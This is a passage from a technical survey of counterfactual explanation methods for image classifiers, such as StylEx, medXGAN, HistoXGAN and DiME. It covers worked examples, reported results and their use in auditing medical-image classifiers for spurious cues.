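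1. Average each change over the remaining images, and ignore any coordinate that raises the logit in both directions.
2. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
3. Remove the images in which this change raised the logit by more than a threshold $t$, since one attribute is enough to explain them.

The table below is a made-up example of how four coordinates affect the logit for "dog" in four pictures of cats. The coordinates have names only to make the table easier to read, since AttFind identifies them by number.

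| Change | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Cat 4 | Average | Average of the opposite change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppier ears | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Larger pupils | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| More open mouth | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Coarser fur | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Coarser fur has the largest average effect, but finer fur also raises the logit, so AttFind ignores this coordinate and selects floppier ears. With a threshold of 2, it then removes cats 1 and 2. For the remaining two cats, the average effect is 0.7 for larger pupils and 1.6 for a more open mouth. AttFind selects the mouth, although the pupils had the larger average over all four cats, and removes cat 3. If finer fur still raises the logit for cat 4, only the pupils are left, with an effect of 0.6. No single change moves cat 4's logit by more than 2.

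Removing images gives AttFind a chance to select a cue that matters in only a few pictures. However, the rule about opposite directions can make AttFind miss a property the classifier uses. For example, if a classifier recognises cats by fur of medium coarseness, both coarser and finer fur lower the classifier's cat score, so AttFind ignores coarseness.

The search changes each of 9,088 coordinates in two directions, so 100 starting pictures require about 1.8 million altered versions. The program has to make them only once, because it applies every change to the starting picture rather than building on earlier selections.

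### Explaining one picture

The attributes with the largest average effect may not matter for a particular picture. Independent selection, one of StylEx's two ways to explain a single prediction, changes each attribute found by AttFind separately, measures the effect on that picture, and shows the few with the largest effects as separate images. For one face that a classifier labelled old, Lang and colleagues found five attributes that each had a considerable effect, and these differed from the ones that were strongest on average.

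Subset selection looks for a combination of changes that together change the label. It makes the most effective change, keeps it, measures the remaining attributes again on the altered image, and repeats until the label changes. Suppose cat 4's logit for "dog" is 1.5 below its logit for "cat", the changes don't affect the "cat" logit, and their effects on the "dog" logit add up. Opening the mouth adds 0.8 to the "dog" logit, floppier ears add 0.6, and larger pupils add another 0.6. The total of 2.0 exceeds the gap, so the label changes. Independent selection would have made each change in a separate image, and the classifier would still label all three "cat". In a real example from Lang and colleagues, three changes to an image of a diseased leaf each had a small effect on the probability of "healthy", but together they changed the label.

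### Ten attributes and the retina result

To test how much of a classifier's behaviour the attributes cover, Lang and colleagues took 1,000 random images for each classifier and measured how often changing at most ten attributes could change the label. They compared StylEx with two alternatives. One ran AttFind on a generator trained without the classifier. The other used an ordinary StyleGAN2 and selected the coordinates whose values differ most between the classes, following the method of Wu and colleagues.

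| Classifier | StylEx | AttFind, generator trained without the classifier | Coordinates that differ most between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Healthy and diseased leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0% | 0% |

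For faces, training on the classifier made almost no difference, presumably because any good generator of faces can draw glasses and moustaches. The search did matter, because a property can differ between two classes without affecting the classifier, and AttFind avoids such properties by measuring the effect directly. For cats and dogs, changing ten attributes changed the label in only a quarter of the images because the animals differ in so many ways. With 40 attributes, the share rose to 94%.

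The retina classifier detects diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy eyes, so changing its coordinates could not reveal that the classifier responds to signs of the disease. Someone who relied on this generator might wrongly conclude from a result of 0% that no visible feature affects the prediction.

When the classifier was part of the training, ten attributes were enough for every image. The project page of *Explaining in Style* names the top two "Exudates" (fatty deposits) and "Cotton Wool" (pale, fluffy patches). Both match known signs of disease, which is important evidence. The 100% result alone would be less convincing, because the generator receives the classifier's output and could have learned to express it in a faint pattern. Such a pattern may still contribute to the effect.

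### What viewers recognised

An attribute is useful only if people can see what it is. In a user study by Lang and colleagues, participants saw two animations of the same attribute and chose which of two further animations showed it again, so guessing would be right half the time. On cats and dogs, participants were correct 93.3% of the time for StylEx and 65% for the coordinates chosen by class difference. On leaves, they were about equally accurate for both, at 91.6% and 91%, but the coordinates chosen by class difference had little effect on the classifier, changing its label for only 14.6% of the images.

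Other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For the strongest attribute of the age classifier, everyone used the word "glasses". For all but one of the StylEx attributes, all the descriptions had a word in common. This was true for fewer than half of the attributes chosen by class difference. These results show that viewers agree on what changes, but not whether they can then predict the classifier's output on new pictures.

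Lang and colleagues warn that the altered images show how the classifier responds, which may differ from the true label. For example, adding glasses doesn't change a person's age, but it may raise the classifier's score for "old" because glasses were more common on older people in the training set.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A large average effect doesn't show whether a prediction depends on an attribute or whether the attribute alone could produce it. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, define a score for each:

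$$\text{NEC} = P(\hat{y}_{A \leftarrow \hat{a}} \mid a, y), \qquad \text{SUF} = P(y_{A \leftarrow a} \mid \hat{a}, \hat{y})$$

Here $a$ means that attribute $A$ is present and $\hat{a}$ that it is absent, while $y$ is a positive prediction and $\hat{y}$ a negative one. The arrow denotes setting the attribute to that value. Necessity is the share of pictures with the attribute and a positive prediction for which removing the attribute makes the prediction negative. Sufficiency is the share of pictures without the attribute and with a negative prediction for which adding the attribute makes the prediction positive.

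The necessity and sufficiency scores can differ greatly. If a classifier labels a picture "dog" whenever it contains floppy ears or a lawn, adding floppy ears to a cat on a sofa is sufficient for the label. But floppy ears are not necessary for a dog on a lawn, because the lawn alone produces the label. If the classifier requires both features, floppy ears are necessary for every "dog" prediction. They are sufficient only in pictures that already have a lawn, so if 30% of the pictures without floppy ears show a lawn, the sufficiency score is 0.3. The scores therefore depend on the set of pictures as well as the classifier.

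Alipour and colleagues made the changed pictures with an existing StyleGAN2 and trained a small network to shift its latent vectors. Given a latent vector and the requested attributes, the network returns a nearby vector whose image should have those attributes. A separate attribute classifier labels the generated pictures for training, so no one has to do it by hand. The researchers applied the method to a classifier trained on CelebA's "attractive" label, using 200 generated faces and six attributes. Heavy make-up and youth had high sufficiency for changing the classifier's output from "unattractive" to "attractive".

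They also tested the scores on a simple formula that predicted attractiveness from the attributes using known weights. Maleness, moustache and baldness had negative weights, and increasing any of them often removed the "attractive" label. Youth and heavy make-up had high positive weights and the highest sufficiency. The scores recovered the main pattern in the weights, but the formula is much simpler than an image classifier, and its attribute values came from the same classifier used to train the shifts.

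Shifting a face towards one attribute often changed others too. Alipour and colleagues regard this as a sign of realism, since attributes are related in real faces, but their calculation assumes that the six attributes are independent. If adding make-up also makes a face look more feminine, the score for make-up includes the effect of apparent gender. They acknowledge that the method doesn't effectively separate the effects of different attributes, and propose modelling how the attributes influence one another.

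### Finding where a classifier fails

Style coordinates can also show what makes a classifier fail. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, trained a StyleGAN2 on handwritten digits, half of them with added blur and noise. They ranked the style coordinates by the average gradient of the classifier's output for the correct digit. This takes much less computation than AttFind because one backward pass gives the gradients for all of an image's coordinates.

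Of the ten coordinates with the strongest influence, three added noise, three deformed the digit, three hid parts of it and one made it fainter. This generator was trained without the classifier, as in the failed retina experiment, but half of its training images contained the blur and noise of interest. However, the gradient only measures the effect of small changes. When Le Coz and colleagues changed the coordinates by larger amounts, they had to skip some highly ranked ones that had no effect on the classification.

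Each search started from an average example of a digit and changed one coordinate, keeping the others fixed, until the classifier's confidence in the correct class fell to 0.5. Some of the resulting images of a 4 were noisy or deformed, but images of a 3 turned into an 8, a 1 or a 5. If the digit really has become an 8, the classifier is right to change its answer, so a person has to check each image before counting it as a failure. All the images came from the generator. Because each search changed only one coordinate, it could also miss failures that require both noise and deformation.

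### Switching concepts on and off

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-VCE, a method that starts with named concepts, whereas style coordinates are named after training. It uses a diffusion model with a layer that predicts the probability of each concept, such as "smiling" or "young", from the noisy image. The user replaces these predictions with chosen zeros and ones, and the model removes the noise to match them. A mask confines the change to the parts of the image that matter most for the concept, and elsewhere the method pulls the image back towards the original.

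On CelebA, C-VCE successfully added a smile in 97.9% of pictures, according to a separate classifier. L-DVCE, an earlier method that guides a diffusion model with a classifier's gradients, succeeded in 99.8%. The average pixel change was 31% smaller with C-VCE, and a face detector failed on 2.4% of its images, compared with 3.8% for L-DVCE. C-VCE's images also had fewer faults such as glowing teeth.

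The concepts belong to the generative model, so switching one on does not show what another classifier uses until that classifier is run on the resulting image. As with editing by instruction, this method can test only concepts that somebody has already listed.

Oueslati and colleagues also tried to add beards to pictures of women, a combination that is rare in CelebA. C-VCE succeeded in 1.3% of cases and mostly left the face unchanged. L-DVCE succeeded in 74.8%, but the beards looked pasted on. When they requested a male face, C-VCE kept the hair length and removed the make-up, because CelebA includes men with long hair but rarely shows men with make-up.

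They present this limit as an advantage because the images stay close to the training data. But it can be a serious drawback when testing a classifier. If beards and apparent gender nearly always occur together, a picture of a bearded woman would show which of them the classifier uses.

### Attributes that occur together

When two attributes are correlated in the training data, the generator may learn a single coordinate that changes both. Even if it learns separate coordinates, it may draw unusual combinations badly. The earlier example required such a combination, either a floppy-eared animal on a sofa or a pointed-eared one on a lawn, to distinguish the classifier that relied on ears from the one that relied on lawns.

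Mild entanglement is easier to correct. Suppose one coordinate changes the ears by 1 unit and the lawn by 0.25, and raises the logit by 2. Another changes the ears by 0.1 and the lawn by 1, and raises the logit by 8. If the classifier responds in proportion to each attribute, with weights $\beta_a$ for ears and $\beta_b$ for lawn, then

$$\beta_a + 0.25\,\beta_b = 2, \qquad 0.1\,\beta_a + \beta_b = 8$$

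The solution is $\beta_a = 0$ and $\beta_b = 8$, so the classifier uses only the lawn. Someone who called the first coordinate "ears" would have wrongly concluded that ears matter. The calculation requires a reliable way to measure both attributes. It fails if both coordinates change the attributes in the same proportion, because the two equations then contain the same information.

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) object that methods with one direction per classifier mix hair colour, make-up and gender. To reduce this entanglement, their method, DiDAE, looks for separate directions in a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images. It describes an image's feature vector as a combination of components from a dictionary. It then changes one component at a time to the highest or lowest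 value found in a set of real images, and a diffusion model turns the result back into a picture.

To find the components a classifier uses, DiDAE first approximates the classifier with a weighted sum of components, which leaves a short list of candidates. It then makes the edited pictures and runs the real classifier on them. An edit counts only if it changes the label and the foundation model, run again on the edited picture, shows that the intended component moved in the requested direction.

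Bender and colleagues tested this on a classifier of freight cars and passenger cars, using a public dictionary of 6,144 components. Browsing the most active components led to "trains", which doesn't distinguish the classes. With DiDAE, they found that graffiti and railway tracks could change the label. The pictures also showed that some automatic names were misleading. The component named "bin" changed the body of the car, and "tracks" was specifically a central view down a receding track. Further training to reduce the classifier's reliance on tracks raised its average accuracy across combinations of class and track from 96.4% to 97.2%, which supports the finding that it had used them.

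However, the check confirms only that the intended component changed, not that the others stayed the same, so an edit that adds tracks and also alters the car could pass. The dictionary also has to contain the relevant feature, just as StylEx's generator has to be able to draw it.

### Attributes that act only in combination

Changing one attribute at a time can miss effects that depend on several attributes. The earlier classifier with logit $8ab - 4$ favors "dog" only when both floppy ears ($a$) and a lawn ($b$) are present. Starting from cats on sofas, AttFind's search towards "dog" would miss both attributes, but its search from dogs on lawns towards "cat" would find them. The reverse holds for a classifier for which either feature is enough. Searching in both directions is worthwhile, but it isn't always enough. If a classifier abruptly switches to "dog" when at least two of four features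 are present, changing one feature won't affect its output for a cat with none of them or a dog with all four.

Subset selection doesn't fully solve this, because it chooses each change by its immediate effect and can miss one that works only in combination with a later change. Testing every pair of the 9,088 coordinates would require about 41 million tests, and more if the direction of each change also varied. DiDAE can decrease one component and increase another in a single edit, which helps when neither change alone is large enough.

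Once two attributes are under suspicion, four versions of a picture are enough to test whether they interact. With $f(a,b)$ as the logit difference, one computes

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

For the classifier with logit $8ab - 4$, this is $4 + 4 + 4 - 4 = 8$. For one with logit $4a + 4b - 4$, whose effects add up, it is $4 - 0 - 0 - 4 = 0$. The calculation should use logits because independent effects can look like an interaction when measured in probabilities. This may have happened with the diseased leaf, where each change had a small effect on the probability but, as Lang and colleagues note, a significant one on the logit.

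## Blending two diagnoses in medical images

Doctors often can't list in advance the features that separate two diagnoses, so medicine has much to gain from a method that needs no such list. A classifier may predict from a stained slice of tumour that a certain gene has mutated, although no pathologist knows what the mutation does to the tissue. The signs, such as a coarser texture or slightly larger cell nuclei, may also be spread over the whole image. A heatmap can show that the classifier depends on the tumour, but not which features of the tumour it uses.

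A visible change in an image blended from one diagnosis to another can support three conclusions: the classifier responds to the feature that changed, the feature is a sign of the disease, or a doctor has learned something from seeing it. Each needs its own evidence. Changing the feature and running the classifier again tests the classifier's response. Showing that the feature is a sign of the disease requires data from real patients, and showing that a doctor has learned something requires testing the doctor on new cases.

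### Separating anatomy from disease

Dravid and Katsaggelos (2021), in *Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Traversal*, started from the observation that a pair of lungs has one healthy state but can show COVID-19 in many ways. Their generator takes two latent vectors, $z_a$ for the anatomy and $z_p$ for the signs of disease. They set $z_p$ to zero to make a healthy image and draw it from a standard Gaussian to make a diseased one.

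They trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and then kept it fixed while the generator learned. With $y$ as the requested class, which determines how they choose $z_p$, and $p_c$ as the classifier's probability, the training objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z_a,y}[\log(1 - D(G(z_a,z_p)))] - \mathbb{E}_{z_a,y}[\log p_c(y \mid G(z_a,z_p))]$$

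The terms with $D$ are the usual adversarial loss between generator and discriminator. The remaining term grows when the classifier gives the requested class a low probability, so the generator learns to produce whatever features raise this classifier's confidence in that class. In *medXGAN*, Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues (2022) named the method and also applied it to a classifier that detects brain tumours in MRI scans.

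To explain a real image $x$ that shows the disease, they search for its two vectors:

$$\arg\min_{z_a,\,z_p} \; \text{MSE}\big(G(z_a,z_p),\,x\big) + \text{BCE}\big(C(G(z_a,z_p)),\,C(x)\big)$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, penalises differences between the classifier's outputs on the reconstruction and the original. Setting $z_p$ to zero gives a healthy version of the same patient, and the images $G(z_a, \alpha z_p)$ progress from healthy to diseased as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The search is fairly stable. It found vectors from different random starts with an average cosine similarity of 0.965 for MRI and 0.994 for X-rays, where 1 means the same direction. The method worked poorly on heavily zoomed images, which were rare in the training data.

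The training objective makes $z_p$ encode the class, but no term stops it from also changing the position of the ribs. In the examples Dravid and colleagues show, the skeleton and the outline of the lungs still stay in place.

The X-ray classifier was right on 75.0% of real images, but its prediction matched the requested class on 93.7% of generated ones. For the MRI classifier, the figures were 85.2% and 99.2%. The generator has evidently learned features that the classifiers respond to, including those that cause their mistakes.

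Both papers report that confidence in the disease rose monotonically along the path. Training produces the overall rise by rewarding opposite predictions at the two ends, but it constrains the images in between much less. In the MRI model, $z_p$ had 100 entries, so a random draw has a length of about 10. Training used such draws and the zero vector, but almost never a vector of length 5, which is the length at the midpoint of a typical path. The discriminator and the classifier term were therefore almost never applied to halfway images. Dravid and colleagues attribute the steady rise to the continuous disease vector, which is plausible, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

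### Integrating gradients along the path

Dravid and colleagues also turn the path into a heatmap. They adapt integrated gradients, a method that usually fades a black image into the real one pixel by pixel and averages each pixel's gradient on the way. Their version, latent integrated gradients, starts from the healthy image and follows the latent path:

$$\text{LIG} = \big[G(z_a, z_p) - G(z_a, 0)\big] \odot \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(G(z_a, \alpha z_p)\big)\, d\alpha$$

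Here $f$ is the confidence in the disease and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Each pixel's attribution is its total change times its average gradient.

These attributions add up to the total change in confidence if the path is straight in pixel space, but they may not if it bends there, as a path that is straight in latent space usually does. Suppose a pixel brightens by 1 during the first half of the path, while its gradient is 0.4, and stays constant during the second half, while its gradient is 0. The pixel has added 0.4 to the confidence, but the formula multiplies its total change of 1 by its average gradient of 0.2, giving an attribution of 0.2. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's rate of change at that moment before averaging, as in the chain rule, would remove the discrepancy.

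On MRI scans, the latent version gave a non-zero attribution to about a fifth as many pixels as the ordinary one. This is partly automatic, because a pixel that the generator doesn't change gets zero. In another test, Dravid and colleagues replaced the pixels that differed most between the healthy and diseased versions with the image's average grey. The classifier's confidence in a tumour fell by 0.97, compared with 0.89 when the pixels that Grad-CAM marked were replaced. For COVID-19, it fell by 0.91 and 0.83 respectively.

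Grey patches can lower the confidence by themselves, but this is still decent evidence that the classifiers respond to the marked regions. We can learn little about COVID-19 from it, since the X-ray classifier was wrong on a quarter of real images. Dravid and colleagues warn that their images reproduce the classifier's biases and errors. They didn't test whether doctors learned anything from the images.

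### Blending tumour types

In 2023, researchers at the University of Chicago applied class-vector interpolation to microscope images of tumours. They trained a class-conditional StyleGAN2 and a classifier separately on the same slides. For each random vector, the generator made one image per class, and the classifier scored both. The researchers called a pair strongly concordant if the classifier assigned each image to its intended class with confidence above 0.75.

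This check is useful because many parts of a slide show only normal tissue, pen marks or blur, and a generator learns to produce those too. For thyroid tumours, 412 of 1,000 random vectors gave strongly concordant pairs. Another classifier design gave nearly the same number, with about 91% overlap, and two smaller networks gave fewer. The check applies to whole images, so it doesn't show which differences within a pair changed the prediction.

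Pathologists reviewed at least 50 strongly concordant images for each kind of tumour, at first without knowing the intended class. They then compared the pairs and named what differed:

| Comparison | Features the pathologists named |
|---|---|
| Lung adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma | Glands and finger-like projections in the former; keratin and bridges between cells in the latter |
| Breast cancer without and with oestrogen receptors | Higher grade, more immune cells and more dead tissue without receptors |
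| Head and neck cancer without and with human papillomavirus | More keratin and irregular nuclei without the virus; inflammation and small, uniform, tightly packed cells with it |
| Thyroid tumours with BRAF-like and RAS-like gene activity | Enlarged, pale, irregular nuclei, elongated follicles and scarring in the BRAF-like tumours |

The features mostly agree with what pathologists already knew. This is good evidence that they mark the disease but weaker evidence about the classifier, because a generator that learns from labelled slides will draw the known differences between two tumours whether or not the classifier uses them. Some lung pairs that passed the check contained no tumour and differed in the amount of dead tissue, and some of the squamous images had an orange tint.

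In class blending, the researchers interpolated between the two class vectors for thyroid tumours. The tissue changed gradually, and the prediction moved smoothly from BRAF-like to RAS-like. Layer blending gives different class vectors to different layers of the generator, so that only the coarse layout or only the fine detail changes class. In a RAS-like thyroid image, giving layers 4 to 6 the BRAF-like vector changed the size and shape of the follicles, the small sacs that make up the gland, but didn't move the prediction towards BRAF-like. Giving layers 7 to 9 the same vector made the nuclei slightly paler and the tissue pinker, and moved the prediction towards BRAF-like.

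Follicle shape can therefore differ between the classes without affecting the classifier, at least in this image. Class blending alone could not have shown this, because it changes the follicles and nuclei together. Layers 7 to 9 still changed both the nuclei and the colour. The program standardised the colours before running the classifier, which makes the nuclei the more likely cause but doesn't rule out colour.

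### Teaching with blended tumours

The same researchers tested whether such images could teach trainee pathologists to recognise a difficult thyroid tumour. Papillary carcinoma, a cancer, usually has BRAF-like gene activity, while a low-risk growth called NIFTP has RAS-like activity. Even experienced pathologists can struggle to tell the two apart.

Six trainees attended an ordinary lecture and then answered 96 questions on images of real tumours. The trainees next spent an hour with synthetic images. An expert had chosen 46 of the 412 concordant pairs for them to study, and seven of these 46 also came as videos of the gradual transition. The trainees could also blend further images themselves. They then answered 96 questions on real tumours from other patients. Their accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.0%, or about six more correct answers each ($p = 0.021$).

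Testing on real images from new patients was a good choice, since recognising more synthetic tumours would be of no use. But no comparison group spent the hour on real images, and the trainees had just practised on 96 questions. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the synthetic images from that of repeated exposure. The blended videos were also only one part of the hour, so the result is even weaker evidence about the effect of blending.

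### One generator for many classifiers

A class-conditional generator needs new training for every pair of diagnoses. Howard, Hieromnimon and colleagues (2024), in *Generative adversarial networks accurately reconstruct pan-cancer histology*, avoid this with HistoXGAN, a generator they trained on 8,120 cases of 29 cancer types. Its latent vector is the list of features that an existing tissue-analysis network extracts from an image. During training, the same network extracts features from the generated image, and the loss penalises any difference from the original list. The generated image may place cells differently, but it should show the same kind of tissue.

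Howard and colleagues explain a classifier by adjusting the feature vector in small gradient steps that raise or lower the prediction, and generating an image at regular intervals. They can also move the vector along a fixed direction, for example from low-grade to high-grade tumours.

The researchers checked the reconstructions with separate networks that predict tumour grade. The predictions for real and reconstructed images correlated at 0.83 or more in every group of patients except one, a breast cancer group from outside the training data, where the correlation was 0.52. In that group, a classifier of breast cancer subtypes also did worse than chance on the reconstructions, though very few of the patients had the rarer subtype. The generator failed on blood smears from leukaemia patients, where it added the supporting tissue of a solid tumour.

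Its most useful result concerns differences between hospitals. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, and a classifier can learn these differences if one diagnosis comes mainly from certain laboratories. Howard and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which site had supplied a breast cancer slide. For many slides, they computed the direction in feature space that most changed the prediction, then broke these directions down into independent components. One component made up 69% of the difference between sites, and the images along it showed the stain changing colour. For a classifier of tumour grade, the largest component made up only 20%. Across several cancers, a single, strongly coloured component accounted for an average of 54% of site prediction.

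Reinhard normalisation, a common colour correction, reduced this to 37% but reversed the direction of the colour change, probably because it overcorrected. Correction with CycleGAN, a generative model, worked better. Colour also contributed to classifiers that predicted the patient's ancestry, though less strongly.

In the lung images, the stain changed along with the cells on the path from adenocarcinoma to squamous cell carcinoma. When Howard and colleagues derived the path from the slides of a single site, the colour hardly changed, so the difference came from the collection of slides rather than the cancers. They then recoloured images to match one cancer or the other, and the classifier's prediction shifted accordingly, which shows that it responds to the stain. The orange tint in the earlier squamous images may have the same origin, since those images came from the same collection.

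HistoXGAN is less convincing as a way to discover new signs of disease. Howard and colleagues trained classifiers to detect two breast cancer alterations that can be treated with targeted drugs, mutations in the gene PIK3CA and a fault in DNA repair. Four pathologists described 22 series of images. As the images changed towards the PIK3CA mutation, the cell bodies became pinker in 68% of the series and more abundant in 45%. As they changed towards the repair fault, the nucleoli, dense spots inside the nuclei, became prominent in 59%, and immune cells increased in 54%. Existing notes on real slides were generally consistent with these findings.

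Howard and colleagues estimate that finding the same associations from real slides would require annotating 200 to 400 of them. This comparison overstates the method's efficiency, because the classifiers had already learned from more than 800 labelled slides, and annotations of real slides were still needed to show that the features occur in patients. The PIK3CA classifier was also weak. It would rank a tumour with the mutation above one without it about 61% of the time, so it responds to at best a weak sign of the mutation.

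### Dermatologists as auditors

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues asked dermatologists to find out what five skin-cancer classifiers respond to, whereas the pathologists above mostly looked for signs of disease. Two of the classifiers were smartphone apps already available to consumers. The journal version of the paper is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

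An improved version of Progressive Exaggeration, trained separately for each classifier, made a benign-looking and a malignant-looking version of the same photograph. One improvement discourages changes to features that don't affect the classifier, which were a weakness of the original method. Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of images and described every difference they saw in their own words, without knowing which classifier the images were made for or which prediction each was meant to produce.

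Darker pigment in the mole was the most frequent difference for all five classifiers, and it usually accompanied a malignant prediction, as it would for a dermatologist. The number of colours mattered too. But the dermatologists also noted changes in the surrounding skin, such as hair, brown spots and a pink tint, and these could push one classifier towards "benign" and another towards "malignant".

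DeGrave and colleagues could test the pink tint directly, because a program can shift a photograph's colour without changing anything else. When they did this to 20,260 real images, more pink made one classifier's predictions more benign and another's more malignant, in line with the generated pairs. This is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that a classifier responds to a named feature, because it doesn't depend on a generator. They couldn't repeat the test for features such as an irregular pigment network, which no program could add or remove cleanly.

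DeGrave and colleagues separately judged, from the medical literature and expert opinion, whether the features indicate melanoma. Pigment does, but the pink tint almost certainly reflects lighting or camera settings. Darker surrounding skin is harder to interpret. It often went with malignant predictions, especially for a classifier trained only on light skin, but the generator may not have separated skin tone from lighting. It would be worrying if a classifier relied on either.

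The dermatologists learned about the classifiers, but the audit didn't test whether this improved their decisions. Their agreement with a classifier was also a poor guide to its quality, since they agreed most often with one of the apps even though other classifiers were more accurate.

### Eyeliner and collar bones

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks on photographs of the eye, images of the retina and chest X-rays. They also added social scientists to the panel. Clinicians described what changed with each attribute, and the whole panel discussed why that attribute might help the classifier.

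Some attributes were familiar medical signs, such as the spokes of a cataract or an enlarged heart, but others clearly weren't. Adding eyeliner to a photograph of an eye raised the predicted probabilities that the person was female and that they had low levels of haemoglobin, a blood protein. Women have low haemoglobin more often than men and wear more make-up, so the classifier had probably learned to use eyeliner as a sign of sex.

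A clinician alone might have missed some of these explanations, or accepted a wrong one. The position of the collar bones influenced a classifier that predicted race from chest X-rays. That position depends partly on whether the patient stands or lies in a hospital bed. The panel expected more bedside X-rays among Black patients, but the attribute suggested the opposite. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a post also titled *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, report that the proportions in this dataset matched the attribute. Without that check, someone could easily have mistaken a difference in how the hospital took the X-rays for a difference in anatomy.

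The panel also found possible new signs. Paler eyelid margins raised the classifier's prediction of poorly controlled blood sugar, perhaps because diabetes affects the oil glands there. This effect on the classifier was measured, but the link in patients is still a hypothesis, and Lang and colleagues say their method doesn't establish causes. They also found attributes that changed visibly in the animations but that no expert could describe or explain, so a doctor may see what a classifier responds to without learning anything from it.

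### Current clinical research

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a set of definitions and recommendations, says that counterfactual explanations "remain an emerging research area" in the field. It warns that generated tissue images can contain artefacts or break biological rules, such as those about the shape of nuclei, and says that experts have to review them.

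Recent studies have therefore put much of their effort into realism. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* reports that experts couldn't distinguish its generated retinal photographs from real ones, though they could often identify its generated cross-sectional scans. *SCALE* (2026) extends counterfactual explanations from small patches to whole slides. In a blinded review, pathologists found its images more plausible than those of earlier methods in 91.7% of comparisons, and judged 96.7% of them consistent with the intended diagnosis. Such results make it less likely that a classifier is responding to a visible fault in the image, but they don't show that the images help doctors make better diagnoses.

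Most of these tools start from a prediction and look for a change in the tissue that would produce it. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* does this with a diffusion model called MoPaDi. *CPathOGen* (2026) instead starts with a change in the tissue that the user requests. The program verifies that the generated image contains the change before the pathology classifier processes it. This tests the classifier's response to a named feature much more directly, but, like other methods based on requested edits, it can only test features that somebody has already thought of.

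## Diffusion and flow models, 2022 to 2026

Progressive Exaggeration and StylEx both train a new GAN for each classifier. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) instead uses an ordinary diffusion model, trained on unlabelled images without the classifier, so one model can explain any classifier that works on the same kind of image. xGEM and latent shift already had this advantage, but their autoencoders blurred the images or lost details that the classifier used.

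The new method, DiME, produced much better images than DiVE, which searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder. Jeanneret and colleagues compared the two on CelebA faces. For smiling, DiVE had an FID of 36.8 and DiME had an FID of 3.17. The flip rate, the share of changed images to which the classifier gave the requested label, was 92.0% for DiVE and 97.6% for DiME. In a later comparison on the same faces, STEEX, a GAN-based method, had an FID of 10.2, which was better than DiVE's but worse than DiME's.

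Jeanneret and colleagues attribute the gain partly to how much of the photograph DiME preserves. DiME adds only some noise to the picture instead of compressing it as an autoencoder does, so the coarse layout remains. It still has trouble with small or unusual objects, and pendants and hands came out with slightly different shapes.

### Adding noise and steering its removal

DiME first mixes the photograph $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

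$$z_\tau = \sqrt{\alpha_\tau}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_\tau}\,\epsilon$$

With $\alpha_\tau = 0.64$, for example, the noisy image is 0.8 times the photograph plus 0.6 times the noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in $\tau$ small steps. At each step it predicts a mean $\mu(z_t)$ and a variance $\Sigma(z_t)$ for the slightly cleaner image. To steer the result towards another class, DiME shifts the mean before drawing that image:

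$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\,\nabla L,\; \Sigma(z_t)\big), \qquad L = \lambda_c L_{class} + \lambda_p L_{perc}$$

The loss $L_{class}$ falls as the classifier's confidence in the target class rises. $L_{perc}$ penalizes distance from the original photograph, measured on features that a standard network extracts, and a small pixel penalty is added to it. The shift therefore moves the image towards both the target class and the original photograph, while the diffusion model keeps it realistic. Jeanneret and colleagues started from step 60 of 200. They set $\lambda_c$ to 8 and raised it to 10 and then 15 if the label did not change.

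Each step draws new random noise, so repeated runs give different explanations for the same photograph. This is useful when a classifier responds to several features, but a single run shows only one of the possible explanations.

Adding and removing noise also changes the classifier's output, even without steering. In a test on a small set of faces, the label changed for 8.6% of them when the diffusion model only denoised them. GANs have a similar problem, since a GAN's reconstruction of a photograph differs from the original. To isolate the effect of steering, one should therefore compare the steered image with an unsteered one made from the same noise, as well as with the photograph.

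### Getting a useful gradient from an ordinary classifier

Steering generation requires the classifier's gradient at every step, but the intermediate images are noisy and the classifier learned from clean photographs. The original guided diffusion method avoids this problem by using a classifier trained on noisy images. That works for generating images, but it can't explain an existing classifier.

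Jeanneret and colleagues measured the effect of the noise. When they computed the gradient on the noisy image, only 19.7% of the faces changed label. Computing it on the original photograph at every step raised this to 70.0%, but the images were much less realistic because that gradient ignores the changes already made. DiME reached 97.9% by giving the classifier a clean image at every step.

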